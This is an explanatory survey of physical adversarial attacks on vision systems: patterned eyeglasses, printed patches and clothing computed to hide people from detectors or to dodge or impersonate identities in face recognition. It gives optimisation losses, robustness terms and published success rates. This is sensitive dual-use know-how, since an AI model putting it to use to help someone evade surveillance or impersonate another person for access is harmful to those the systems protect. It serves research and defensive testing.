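# Physical Adversarial Attacks with Clothing, Eyewear and Printed Patches, and How Feasible They Are

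## What physical adversarial attacks are and what they target

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a real object that makes image-recognition software give a wrong answer about a camera's picture of it. For example, software that draws boxes around pedestrians in surveillance footage can miss someone wearing a printed square on the chest, and glasses with patterned frames can make a face-recognition system return another person's name. The attacker computes the pattern in advance to cause the error, though to a human it just looks like a strange print.

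An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Christian Szegedy and co-workers, who found that adding noise too faint for a human to notice to an image file could change a neural network's answer. For an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while keeping the size of δ under some limit ε. How size is measured depends on the attack. Attacks on image files commonly limit how much any pixel may change, so that nobody notices. A worn pattern can instead change only the pixels that the item covers, called the mask, but the colours there can be as vivid as the printer can produce. The mask for a pair of glasses is small, which *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep faces unrecognisable,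 gives as the reason for larger patches and stickers.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, define a digital attack as one that changes pixels after the camera has formed the image, and a physical attack as one that happens earlier, in the scene or at the lens. The distinction matters for someone on the street because changing pixels requires hacking into the camera system, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out. An attacker also can't alter parts of the scene such as the sky, so most physical attacks are confined to the object itself.

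The carrier is the item that bears the pattern. A patch is a flat printed sheet that a person holds up or fixes to a surface. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) measured 24 cm by 24 cm. A garment may have one printed panel or a pattern all over. To make an all-over pattern work from several angles, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes printing a repeating tile on cloth and then tailoring the cloth. Glasses carry the pattern on the front of the frames. All of these are inert objects that the attacker brings along, whereas makeup alters the skin, projected light needs a running lamp, and a sticker on the lens needs access to the camera. One advantage of light over print is that it can be invisible to bystanders, as the infrared beams in *Invisible Mask* (2018) were.

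### What the software takes in and puts out

An image classifier takes a whole picture and assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, so an attack succeeds when any wrong label gets a higher probability than the right one.

An object detector must find and label every object in the picture at once. For each object, it returns a box (four numbers), a category and a confidence score.

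A face recogniser works on a face that a separate detector has already found and cropped. Some recognisers are classifiers whose labels are people. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked three of these in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), whose labels covered 10, 143 and 2,622 people. Other recognisers turn the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two photographs of the same person, and score its similarity to the embedding of each stored photograph.

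Detectors and face recognisers score many possible detections and matches, and a confidence threshold determines which ones count. A detector discards every box that scores below the threshold, and a face recogniser declares no match if the score is below it. The operator sets the threshold and has to trade one kind of error for another, because lowering it to detect people in shadow also produces boxes around objects such as coat stands. The US standards institute, NIST (2017), plots the rate of false matches against the threshold for the face-recognition algorithms it tests, so that buyers can choose a value that suits their application. For searches of large databases, NIST (2019) distinguishes identification, where the threshold is above zero, from investigation, where it is zero and the software returns its best candidates however weak they are.

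### Why a person is harder to hide than to mislabel

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, sort most detectors into two designs. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a first network turns the image into a coarse grid of features and evaluates several candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes at each grid position. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object, and adjusts the box's position and dimensions. A second network then labels the contents of the high-scoring boxes. A one-stage detector scores and labels boxes in the same pass, which is faster. The best-known one-stage family is YOLO. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they work for a company that develops it.

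A grid of 40 by 40 positions with nine candidate boxes at each has 14,400 candidates, and according to Wu and colleagues, hundreds or thousands usually overlap a single object. To avoid reporting the same person hundreds of times, most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes.

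Suppose a detector produces five candidate boxes for one man, with scores of 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.56, and the threshold is 0.5. Normally it keeps the highest-scoring box and discards the other four. If a pattern on his shirt lowers the top score to 0.05, the detector still detects him because it keeps the 0.91 box instead. To hide him, the pattern must bring all five scores below 0.5 at once. To fool a classifier, it would only have to change which label scores highest.

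There is some evidence that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Wu and colleagues cite a test in which popular detectors, including Faster R-CNN, reliably recognised altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier. Hiding a person from a detector is still possible because its candidate detections are not independent. They draw on the same grid of features, and a pattern in the middle of the torso lies inside many of them. When Wu and colleagues mapped a YOLO detector's objectness scores with and without a patch, the scores dropped at the positions of the people wearing it.

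Some newer detectors skip the suppression step. YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer-based DETR family are trained to output one box per object. They still score many candidates internally, and the little evidence available doesn't suggest that hiding from them is easier. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, computed a patch against each of several detectors and pasted it digitally onto photographs of people. They counted only photographs in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of these against YOLO11s, an older model that relies on suppression, on 65.3% against YOLO26s and on 61.9% against RT-DETRv2, a DETR descendant. The three detectors differ in many other ways, so these results can't show how skipping suppression affects the attack.

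Liang and colleagues also tested small vision-language models, which take a written request to locate the person and return the coordinates of a box. These models have no confidence score to threshold, and some of them in effect always return a box. One such model, Qwen3-VL-2B, failed on 20.1% of the photographs, nearly always by putting the box on neither the person nor the patch. For a robot or a car, returning a misplaced box may be worse than returning no box.

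### Hiding, dodging and impersonation

Attacks on detectors usually aim to hide a person or object so that the software fails to report it at all. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, a detection system drew boxes around volunteers going about normal activities until they put on the patches, and then drew none. This demonstration doesn't establish how often hiding works, and the researchers also varied the distance and viewing angle.

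An attacker facing a face recogniser can attempt dodging or impersonation. Dodging means being recognised as anyone else, or getting no match if the system has a threshold. Impersonation means being recognised as one chosen person. For systems that use embeddings, *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) defines dodging as altering the attacker's image so that it no longer matches the attacker, and impersonation as altering it so that it matches the victim. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier, since any wrong answer will do. An attacker can also hide from the face detector, so that the recogniser never receives a face. The artist Adam Harvey tried this with makeup and hair styling, though the result looked very odd.

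A stricter threshold makes hiding and dodging easier but impersonation harder, because a middling score no longer counts as a detection or match. In the first eyeglass experiment, one wearer passed for a chosen actress in 87.87% of images, but in only 48.48% once Sharif and colleagues required a minimum probability. When an investigator runs a search with no threshold, a weak score alone doesn't protect a dodger, who must rank too low to appear on the list of candidates.

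An intruder may want to impersonate someone, for instance to unlock a laptop that checks its owner's face, and may need to succeed only once if the system allows retries. Someone avoiding surveillance, whether a criminal or a shopper who dislikes being tracked, wants to avoid being detected or recognized in almost every frame, since one good frame can be enough to identify them. Attackers may also need to avoid making people suspicious. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) remark that odd-looking glasses may not matter when unlocking a phone but could easily give the wearer away at an airport where staff monitor the system. Glasses that look ordinary also let the wearer blame the software.

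The other group is engineers, who want to find failures in their own systems before anyone else does. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognisers, lets them vary the kind of alteration, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and whether a pattern must work on one image or many.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate directly how to change each pixel of the pattern to lower a score. An engineer testing a product would naturally have this access. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals but may still be able to submit images and see the results, as with commercial face-recognition services. An attacker who can't do even that has to compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Wei and colleagues use "grey-box"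 for cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. In the *FACESEC* experiments, knowing the architecture helped black-box attackers significantly more than knowing the training data.

Nine of the eleven attacks on person detection that Wei and colleagues tabulate are white-box, although a stranger in front of a shop camera normally has only black-box access.

### Counting successes: ASR and AP

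The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images or video frames in which the attack reaches its goal, as defined by the researchers. Wu and colleagues count a success when no box appears on the person, a partial success when a box covers less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. These results depend on the threshold, the minimum score a box needs to appear. In a hypothetical ten-frame clip of someone in a patterned shirt, a frame would count as a success only if the highest score of any box on the wearer fell below the threshold.

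| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Threshold 0.5 | hidden | hidden | hidden | found | hidden | hidden | hidden | found | hidden | hidden |
| Threshold 0.25 | found | found | hidden | found | found | hidden | found | found | hidden | found |

The attack success rate is 80% at the first threshold and 30% at the second, with the same shirt, footage and detector. An operator who suspected people were wearing such shirts could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

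Real detectors behave like this too. For YOLO26s, Liang and colleagues measured a success rate of 40.7% at a threshold of 0.1 and 67.9% at 0.7. For GDINO-Tiny, a detector that takes text prompts, the rate rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. Researchers also use different thresholds. *DynamicPAE* (2024) counts an attack as successful when the target's confidence is below 0.5, while *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, uses 0.30 because a popular collection of ready-made detectors used that value.

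Average precision (AP) is meant to avoid this problem. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present who get a box. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. A good detector has a high AP, and an attacker tries to lower it. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, YOLOv2 had an AP for people of 63.6 on unaltered images and 10.7 with a patch computed against it. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0, so covering the torso accounts for part of the fall.

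AP has its own problems. It can still depend on a confidence threshold. *DynamicPAE* reports it once without the boxes below 50% confidence and once without those below 1%, and the second is the harder test for an attack. AP can also fall even when the software still detects the person. Wu and colleagues found that printed shirts looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate, because detectors that did find the wearer tended to draw several fragmentary boxes, which would still have alerted a guard watching the screen. For face detectors, *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) instead uses recall with the threshold high enough to keep precision above 0.99, which is closer to how someone would run a real system.

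The choice of measure also depends on the target. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), studies of person detection have mainly reported the change in precision, while studies of face recognition have favoured attack success rate (ASR). Published figures for a shirt and a pair of glasses therefore often measure different things.

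## How a pattern is computed to survive printing and photography

Attackers compute almost every pattern in this field by the same process. The attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern, pastes it digitally onto photographs, runs the target model on them, and calculates how far the output is from the desired mistake. The attacker then changes the pattern slightly to reduce that distance and repeats the process with the new pattern. This is much like training a neural network, except that the attacker adjusts part of the images instead of the network.

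### The loop, step by step

The attacker first chooses the mask. For a photograph x, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, give the altered image in its simplest form as

x′ = (1 − M) ∘ x + M ∘ δ

Here δ is an image containing the pattern, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is a grid of the same size as δ, with a 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern replaces the photograph where M is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike in a digital attack, δ needs no limit on how much it changes the pixels.

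A bigger mask lets the attacker change more pixels. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, pasted a patch onto pedestrians at several sizes. As the patch's scale relative to the person shrank, the detector's average precision (AP) rose from 1.64 at 0.3 to 17.27 at 0.2 and 74.60 at 0.1. Glasses provide very little area. The frames that Sharif and colleagues used covered about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 pixel face image, or some 3,300 pixels.

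The next step is to render the pattern onto training images. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 photographs of people from a public collection, used a detector to locate everyone in them, and pasted a resized copy of the patch, which began as random noise, over each person. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, point out that this method needs no hand-labelled images, because the detector supplies the boxes. A patch trained on thousands of strangers should work for anyone who carries it. Sharif and colleagues instead used 30 to 50 photographs of the person who would wear the glasses, so each pair was specific to one wearer.

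The attacker then runs the model on the altered images and computes a loss L, a number that shrinks as the output approaches the desired mistake. With white-box access, backpropagation (the standard way of training networks) gives the gradient of the loss, which states for every pixel of the pattern how much L would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Each pixel then takes a small step in the opposite direction:

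δ ← δ − α · ∂L/∂δ

where α sets the size of the step. Sharif and colleagues stopped after 300 rounds because further ones brought little benefit. The calculation has to run backwards through everything between the pattern and the loss, so attackers need versions of resizing, rotating and pasting that they can differentiate.

### Strong colours in a small area

A change too faint to see can fool a face recogniser when made in an image file, but it would be lost in printing. When Sharif and colleagues let their software alter any pixel of the face in an image file, it fooled the recogniser in every attempt, changing each pixel by an average of only 1.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. But when they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as large. Nobody can repaint a real face pixel by pixel, either.

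Faint changes to a picture sometimes survive printing and photography. A printer that darkened all colours equally, for example, would leave the differences between neighbouring pixels mostly intact. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which faintly altered pictures, printed on paper and photographed almost straight on with a phone, still fooled a classifier. Such pictures stop working when the angle and lighting vary, as they always do when a person carries the pattern past a camera.

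Confining the changes to the glasses reduced the attacks' success surprisingly little, at least on image files. Dodging still succeeded in every attempt against all three of Sharif and colleagues' recognisers, and the success rate for impersonation fell only against the one that could recognise 2,622 people, to 91.67%. However, *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) explains that a pattern confined to a small area tends to attract attention, because its pixels must be changed much more strongly to have the same effect as a change to the entire image.

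### A loss for each goal

For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues use the standard classification loss, which is in essence

L = −log p(target)

where p(target) is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the chosen person. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.9 it is 0.1, so reducing the loss makes the wearer look more like the target to the software. For dodging they reverse the sign and use the wearer's own identity, L = log p(wearer). Against a recogniser that compares embeddings, an attacker can raise or lower the similarity score instead.

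Hiding takes more care because many candidate boxes can each report the same person. Wu and colleagues apply a penalty to all of them at once:

L = E Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is the raw objectness score of box i, before the detector converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. A positive score means the box contains something. The sum runs over all boxes, and E is the average over training images and simulated viewing conditions.

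Suppose three boxes have scores of 2, −0.5 and −3. They contribute 3² = 9, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0 to the penalty, for a total of 9.25. The slope of the penalty is 2(S + 1) for scores above −1 and zero below that, which gives 6, 1 and 0. The optimiser therefore works mainly on lowering the first score, where the box currently detects the person, and a little on the second, which is negative but close enough to zero to be a risk. It doesn't try to lower the third because that would use up some of the pattern's limited capacity for no benefit.

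If the attacker stops at −1, an operator could still detect some people by lowering the confidence threshold. Detectors commonly use a logistic function to convert raw scores to confidences, and a raw score of −1 becomes about 0.27. A threshold of 0.25 could therefore catch people whose boxes ended up just below −1.

Thys and colleagues use a simpler method, reducing only the highest score in the image. If a man has boxes at 0.94 and 0.91, the optimiser lowers the first until it falls below the second, then works on the second. They also tested which score to attack by pasting patches into images digitally, with the threshold set so that the detector found everyone when no patch was present. The detector still found 87.14% of people with a patch of random noise and 77.58% with a patch that lowered the score for the label "person". It found 26.46% with a patch that lowered objectness and 39.31%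 with one that lowered the product of the two scores. Lowering the label score tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that wasn't trained to recognise teddy bears.

More recent losses have additional targets, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* optimizes a patch to lower the detector's confidence, distort box coordinates and disrupt non-maximum suppression.

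An attacker who wants one pattern to work on several detectors can compute it against the sum of their losses, as Wu and colleagues do, but most of the improvement may then come from the easiest detector. Xu and colleagues instead give more weight to whichever detector the pattern currently fools least. In their digital tests, a T-shirt pattern computed with equal weights succeeded in 60% of frames against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. With adjustable weights, the figures were 53% and 47%, a loss of 7 points on the easier detector and a gain of 15 on the harder one.

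### Optimising for many views at once

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the wearer turns slightly. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with this by optimising the average result over many simulated views. For a worn pattern, it amounts to

minimise over δ: E [ L( (1 − Mₜ) ∘ x + Mₜ ∘ t(δ) ) ], with t drawn at random from T

T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, t is one condition in that range, such as a 12-degree rotation with slight darkening, and Mₜ is the mask moved to match t. If one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 5 from the side, and another has a loss of 1 from both, the first works better in a head-on photograph. EOT selects the second because its average loss is 1, compared with 2.55 for the first.

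The software cannot average over every possible view, so it averages over a new sample at each step. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step. Because rendering was slow, they reused up to 32 views from the previous step.

The range T depends on the carrier. Glasses sit in nearly the same place on every face, and Sharif and colleagues moved them by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Athalye and colleagues wanted an object that worked from any direction, so they allowed every rotation. They also varied the lighting from half to double the normal brightness. Clothing also requires models of the folds in the cloth and the shape of the body. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), for example, renders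 a full three-dimensional figure in sun, rain, dusk and darkness.

EOT works well within the range of views it simulates. Athalye and colleagues computed patterns for 1,000 flat images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, and on average the classifier gave that label in 96.4% of random views. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. They then printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. This is good evidence that patterns computed with a crude simulation can work on real objects, although only two objects were tested and the pattern covered the whole surface of each.

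A wider range is harder to cover because one pattern has to work in more views. Athalye and colleagues found that it generally requires a larger change to the object, and that some ranges are impossible to cover. For example, no pattern survives if every pixel can turn into any colour at random. EOT also does not guarantee that a pattern will work outside the simulated range, so a patch optimised for rotations of up to 20 degrees may fail when the camera sees it at 40.

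Real photographs can replace some of the simulation. Sharif and colleagues did not need to model natural changes in pose because their pictures of the wearer already included them. But someone has to take the pictures, and they cover only the conditions in which they were taken. Theirs came from a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the subject.

### Keeping the pattern smooth

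An optimiser working pixel by pixel often produces something like coloured static, which a camera can't record accurately. Most attackers therefore add a penalty called total variation (TV):

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

The sum runs over all pixels, with i and j giving the row and column, and each term measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right. For a single row of pixels, the TV is the sum of the jumps. The row 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has one jump and a TV of 0.6, while 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has three jumps and a TV of 1.8. From far enough away, a camera blends each neighbouring pair in the second row into 0.5 and the pattern disappears, while the first row still shows a dark half and a light half.

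Wu and colleagues had another reason for using total variation (TV). Their software shrinks the patch to fit each person, and some of its pixels almost never affect the shrunken copy. The detector's scores can't show how to change those pixels, so they would keep their random starting values. A small TV penalty brings their values closer to those of neighbouring pixels.

### Colours that a printer can produce

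A screen can show colours that a printer can't reproduce. To steer the pattern away from these, Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score (NPS). For a pixel p̂ and a set P of printable colours, it is the product of the pixel's distances to all of them:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, over all p in P

Suppose the printer can produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.5 is 0.3 away from each, so its score is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A pixel of 0.2 scores 0 × 0.6 = 0. The pattern's penalty is the sum of its pixels' scores. To find P, the set of printable colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all colours and photographed it. This gave them over 10,000 printable colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computing time.

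Thys and colleagues credit the score to Sharif and colleagues but define it differently, using only the distance to the nearest printable colour, so the pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3. Both versions give zero for a printable colour, but other colours can score very differently. If a pixel were 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, Sharif and colleagues' product would be about one billionth, while the nearest-colour version would give 0.5. The same weight on the penalty would therefore have a very different effect in the two papers.

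With these terms, Sharif and colleagues' complete objective is

minimise over δ: Σ L(x′) + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ)

where the sum runs over their photographs of the wearer. They set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25, which worked, though they lacked the computing power to explore many alternatives.

Printers also reproduce printable colours inaccurately. If a printer darkens every colour by a fifth, an attacker who wants a brightness of 0.4 has to request 0.5. Sharif and colleagues measured how requested colours map to printed ones and used this map to correct the finished pattern just before printing.

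Xu and colleagues dropped the printability score because they found that its weight was hard to choose and its lack of smoothness hindered the optimisation. Instead, they printed a palette on a T-shirt, matched 960 screen colours to the printed colours, and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the printed colour from the screen colour. They apply this formula during optimisation, so the detector receives the predicted cloth colours from the start. Unprintable colours need no separate penalty because the formula replaces them with what the printer would produce.

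A fixed colour map works only if the printer makes the same errors every time. The errors of Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer varied, so they included colour error in EOT, randomly scaling each of the red, green and blue channels by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3. They expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of the printer, would have let them use a less visible pattern.

### Making it look like something ordinary

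A pattern computed to survive printing and photography can still look bizarre. Wei and colleagues distinguish "meaningless" patches, which resemble no real object, from "meaningful" ones, which a person could recognise as a picture or a sticker.

One way to make a pattern less conspicuous is to add another penalty to the loss:

L = L(attack) + λ · D(δ)

D measures how far the pattern is from the desired appearance, and λ sets how much that matters. Athalye and colleagues measure D in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equally different to the human eye. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, the penalty suppresses fine noise and blends the patch with the clothing around it. If λ is zero, appearance doesn't count. As λ grows, the optimiser rejects more changes that would help the attack but look wrong, until the result is ordinary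 cloth. The attacker can choose any λ in between, but a small D doesn't mean that the pattern looks like anything in particular. The pedestrian-detection paper lists naturalness as something still to improve and suggests disguising the patch as a common pattern.

*AdvTiles* instead limits the optimiser to small camouflage tiles in a fixed set of colours, which together make up a shirt and trousers. The optimiser adjusts the shapes on each tile and chooses which tile goes in each position, with penalties for visible seams. In simulation, the clothes had an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. This shows that an effective pattern can look like camouflage, though this one covered most of the body, which a patch doesn't.

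The main alternative to a penalty is to search inside an image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. (The name refers to the contest between the two and has nothing to do with adversarial attacks.) After training on real photographs, the generator G produces a plausible picture for most values of z. Hu and colleagues take such a generator, leave it unchanged, and adjust z instead of the pixels:

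minimise over z: L( G(z) ) + 0.1 · TV( G(z) )

The generator is set to produce dogs, so the search moves from one dog picture to another until it finds one that hides people. Values of z, the generator's input, that are far from zero are unlike those used in training and give stranger images, so a limit τ caps the size of every number in z. Raising τ makes the attack stronger and the dog less convincing.

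The cost comes from having fewer choices. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values to adjust, whereas Hu and colleagues' z has 120 numbers. They compared their patches with an unrestricted one, computed with Thys and colleagues' method, on a scale where the detector scores 100 without any patch and a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Natural-looking patch made for this detector | Unrestricted patch |
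|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 12.06 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 34.93 | 22.51 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 10.02 | 8.74 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 22.63 | 12.89 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 8.67 | 3.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 42.47 | 39.41 |

The unrestricted patch outperformed the natural-looking patches on all six detectors, by 1 to 12 points, even though it was trained only on YOLO and each natural-looking patch was trained on the detector it was tested on. But people found the natural-looking patches more convincing. In a survey of 24 people, 66.7% and 75.0% called two patches from the generator natural, compared with 8.3% for one of Thys and colleagues' patches. In a second survey, 100% called a real photograph of a dog natural, so people could still see a difference.

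The table may understate how much a natural look weakens a patch in real use, because these patches always faced the camera squarely. Hu and colleagues also tried adding rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering all at once. Under these conditions, a patch trained without any of the changes left the detector with a score of 63.37, and one trained with all of them left it only slightly lower, at 60.44. They suspect that the GAN may not be able to generate any image that survives so many changes. If so, requiring a patch to look natural limits how robust EOT can make it.

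Attackers can also train a generator themselves. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) adds the attack loss to a GAN's usual training, so the generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the face recogniser. Sharif and colleagues had earlier trained a generator to draw eyeglass frames.

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. Many of them work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder expands at the end. An attacker can keep the noise-removing network and the decoder fixed and change only the latent. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), some researchers combine this with EOT, and others start from a style the user chooses.

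*Diffusion to Confusion* argues that diffusion models produce better and more varied images than GANs, which sometimes produce only near-copies of a few images. It is less clear whether diffusion models also reduce the attack strength lost by making a patch look natural. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) describes its attacks as "competitive" with similar methods, but other natural-looking patches are easier to match than unrestricted ones.

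## Printed patches held by a person or stuck on an object

Adversarial patterns are easiest to make and simulate on a flat printed sheet, because it doesn't stretch or fold like cloth. Researchers started with patches that changed a classifier's output, then targeted road signs, and later tried to hide people from detection.

### The first patches, 2017 to 2019

Brown, Mané and colleagues (*Adversarial Patch*, 2017) made a round sticker that makes image classifiers label a picture "toaster" whatever else is in it. They designed it using EOT over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so that an attacker could use it without knowing the scene. When they placed a printed copy on a table beside a banana, the VGG16 classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

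A classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several objects. Brown and colleagues think it learns to label the most salient object, and that their sticker is more salient than any real object. As a control, they replaced the sticker with a photograph of a toaster, which worked far less well.

That comparison was entirely digital. For the printed sticker, "Adversarial Patch" includes photographs and a video but no success rate. On a phone app that the researchers hadn't trained against, the sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the image. They didn't test detectors, but expected a detector to label the sticker a toaster and find everything else as usual, in which case the sticker wouldn't hide anyone.

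Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. An abstract design worked from all 15 positions they tried, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Stickers designed to look like graffiti worked from 10 of the 15 positions.

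However, the team had trained the classifier themselves on only 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of every image by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the abstract design produced the speed-limit label only 70% of the time. A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene before classifying it, and the detectors tested in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) still recognised the stickered signs.

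The sticker team then attacked a detector directly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found at first that their patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. They added random positions and rotations to the optimisation, computed new patterns against YOLOv2, and filmed the altered signs while approaching from 30 feet (9 m). These are the shares of video frames in which each detector reported no stop sign:

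| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The Faster R-CNN figures may overstate how well the attack works, because that detector's default confidence threshold was 80%, compared with the 10% the team set for YOLOv2, and the paper gives no figure for an unaltered sign. Even so, the stickers worked against it in fewer than one in five frames outdoors. The team also tested the detectors alone, whereas a car would normally combine several frames before deciding what to do.

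People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs because they vary more in appearance, and a board held at the chest leaves the head and legs in view, whereas a poster can cover a whole sign. Thys and colleagues, who believed they were the first to try hiding people, tested a printed cardboard square about 40 cm across against YOLOv2. During optimisation, their software had always placed the patch at the centre of the person. In their digital tests, the patch was off-centre when it failed. The holder also had to keep the printed board in the right place on camera. They judged that the board worked "quite well" but didn't count the frames in which it succeeded. They reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

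### How much the pattern adds to covering the body

Part of a patch's effect comes from covering the torso, so Wu and colleagues compared their trained patches with plain grey, random noise, and a crop of a Georges Seurat painting of people in a park. They chose the painting because its figures and umbrellas resemble the patch they had trained against YOLOv2.

Using the same 10,000 training photographs each time, they computed patches against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. One version, R50-C4, works from a single grid of features, and the other, R50-FPN, from several grids of different fineness. They then pasted each patch onto people in test photographs and measured every detector's AP:

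| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | R50-C4 | R50-FPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Random noise | 52.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| Computed against YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed against YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| Computed against R50-C4 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
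| Computed against R50-FPN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |

On YOLOv2, the grey rectangle lowered AP by 15.6 points and the trained pattern lowered it by another 37.3, so covering the body explains about 30% of the total drop. On R50-FPN, the grey rectangle lowered AP by 32.2 points and the pattern trained on YOLOv2 lowered it by only another 28.5. Without the grey control, the pattern's effect on R50-FPN would seem about twice as large as it was. The painting lowered AP about as much as the grey rectangle, so a busy picture of people adds little to the effect of covering the body.

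Patches transferred well from YOLO to Faster R-CNN but less well in the other direction. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the AP of both versions of Faster R-CNN more than the patches computed against those versions did. The R50-C4 patch left YOLOv3 with an AP of 57.6, just 8 points lower than with the grey patch. The R50-FPN patch reduced YOLOv3's AP to 40.2, but was still much less effective than the two YOLO patches.

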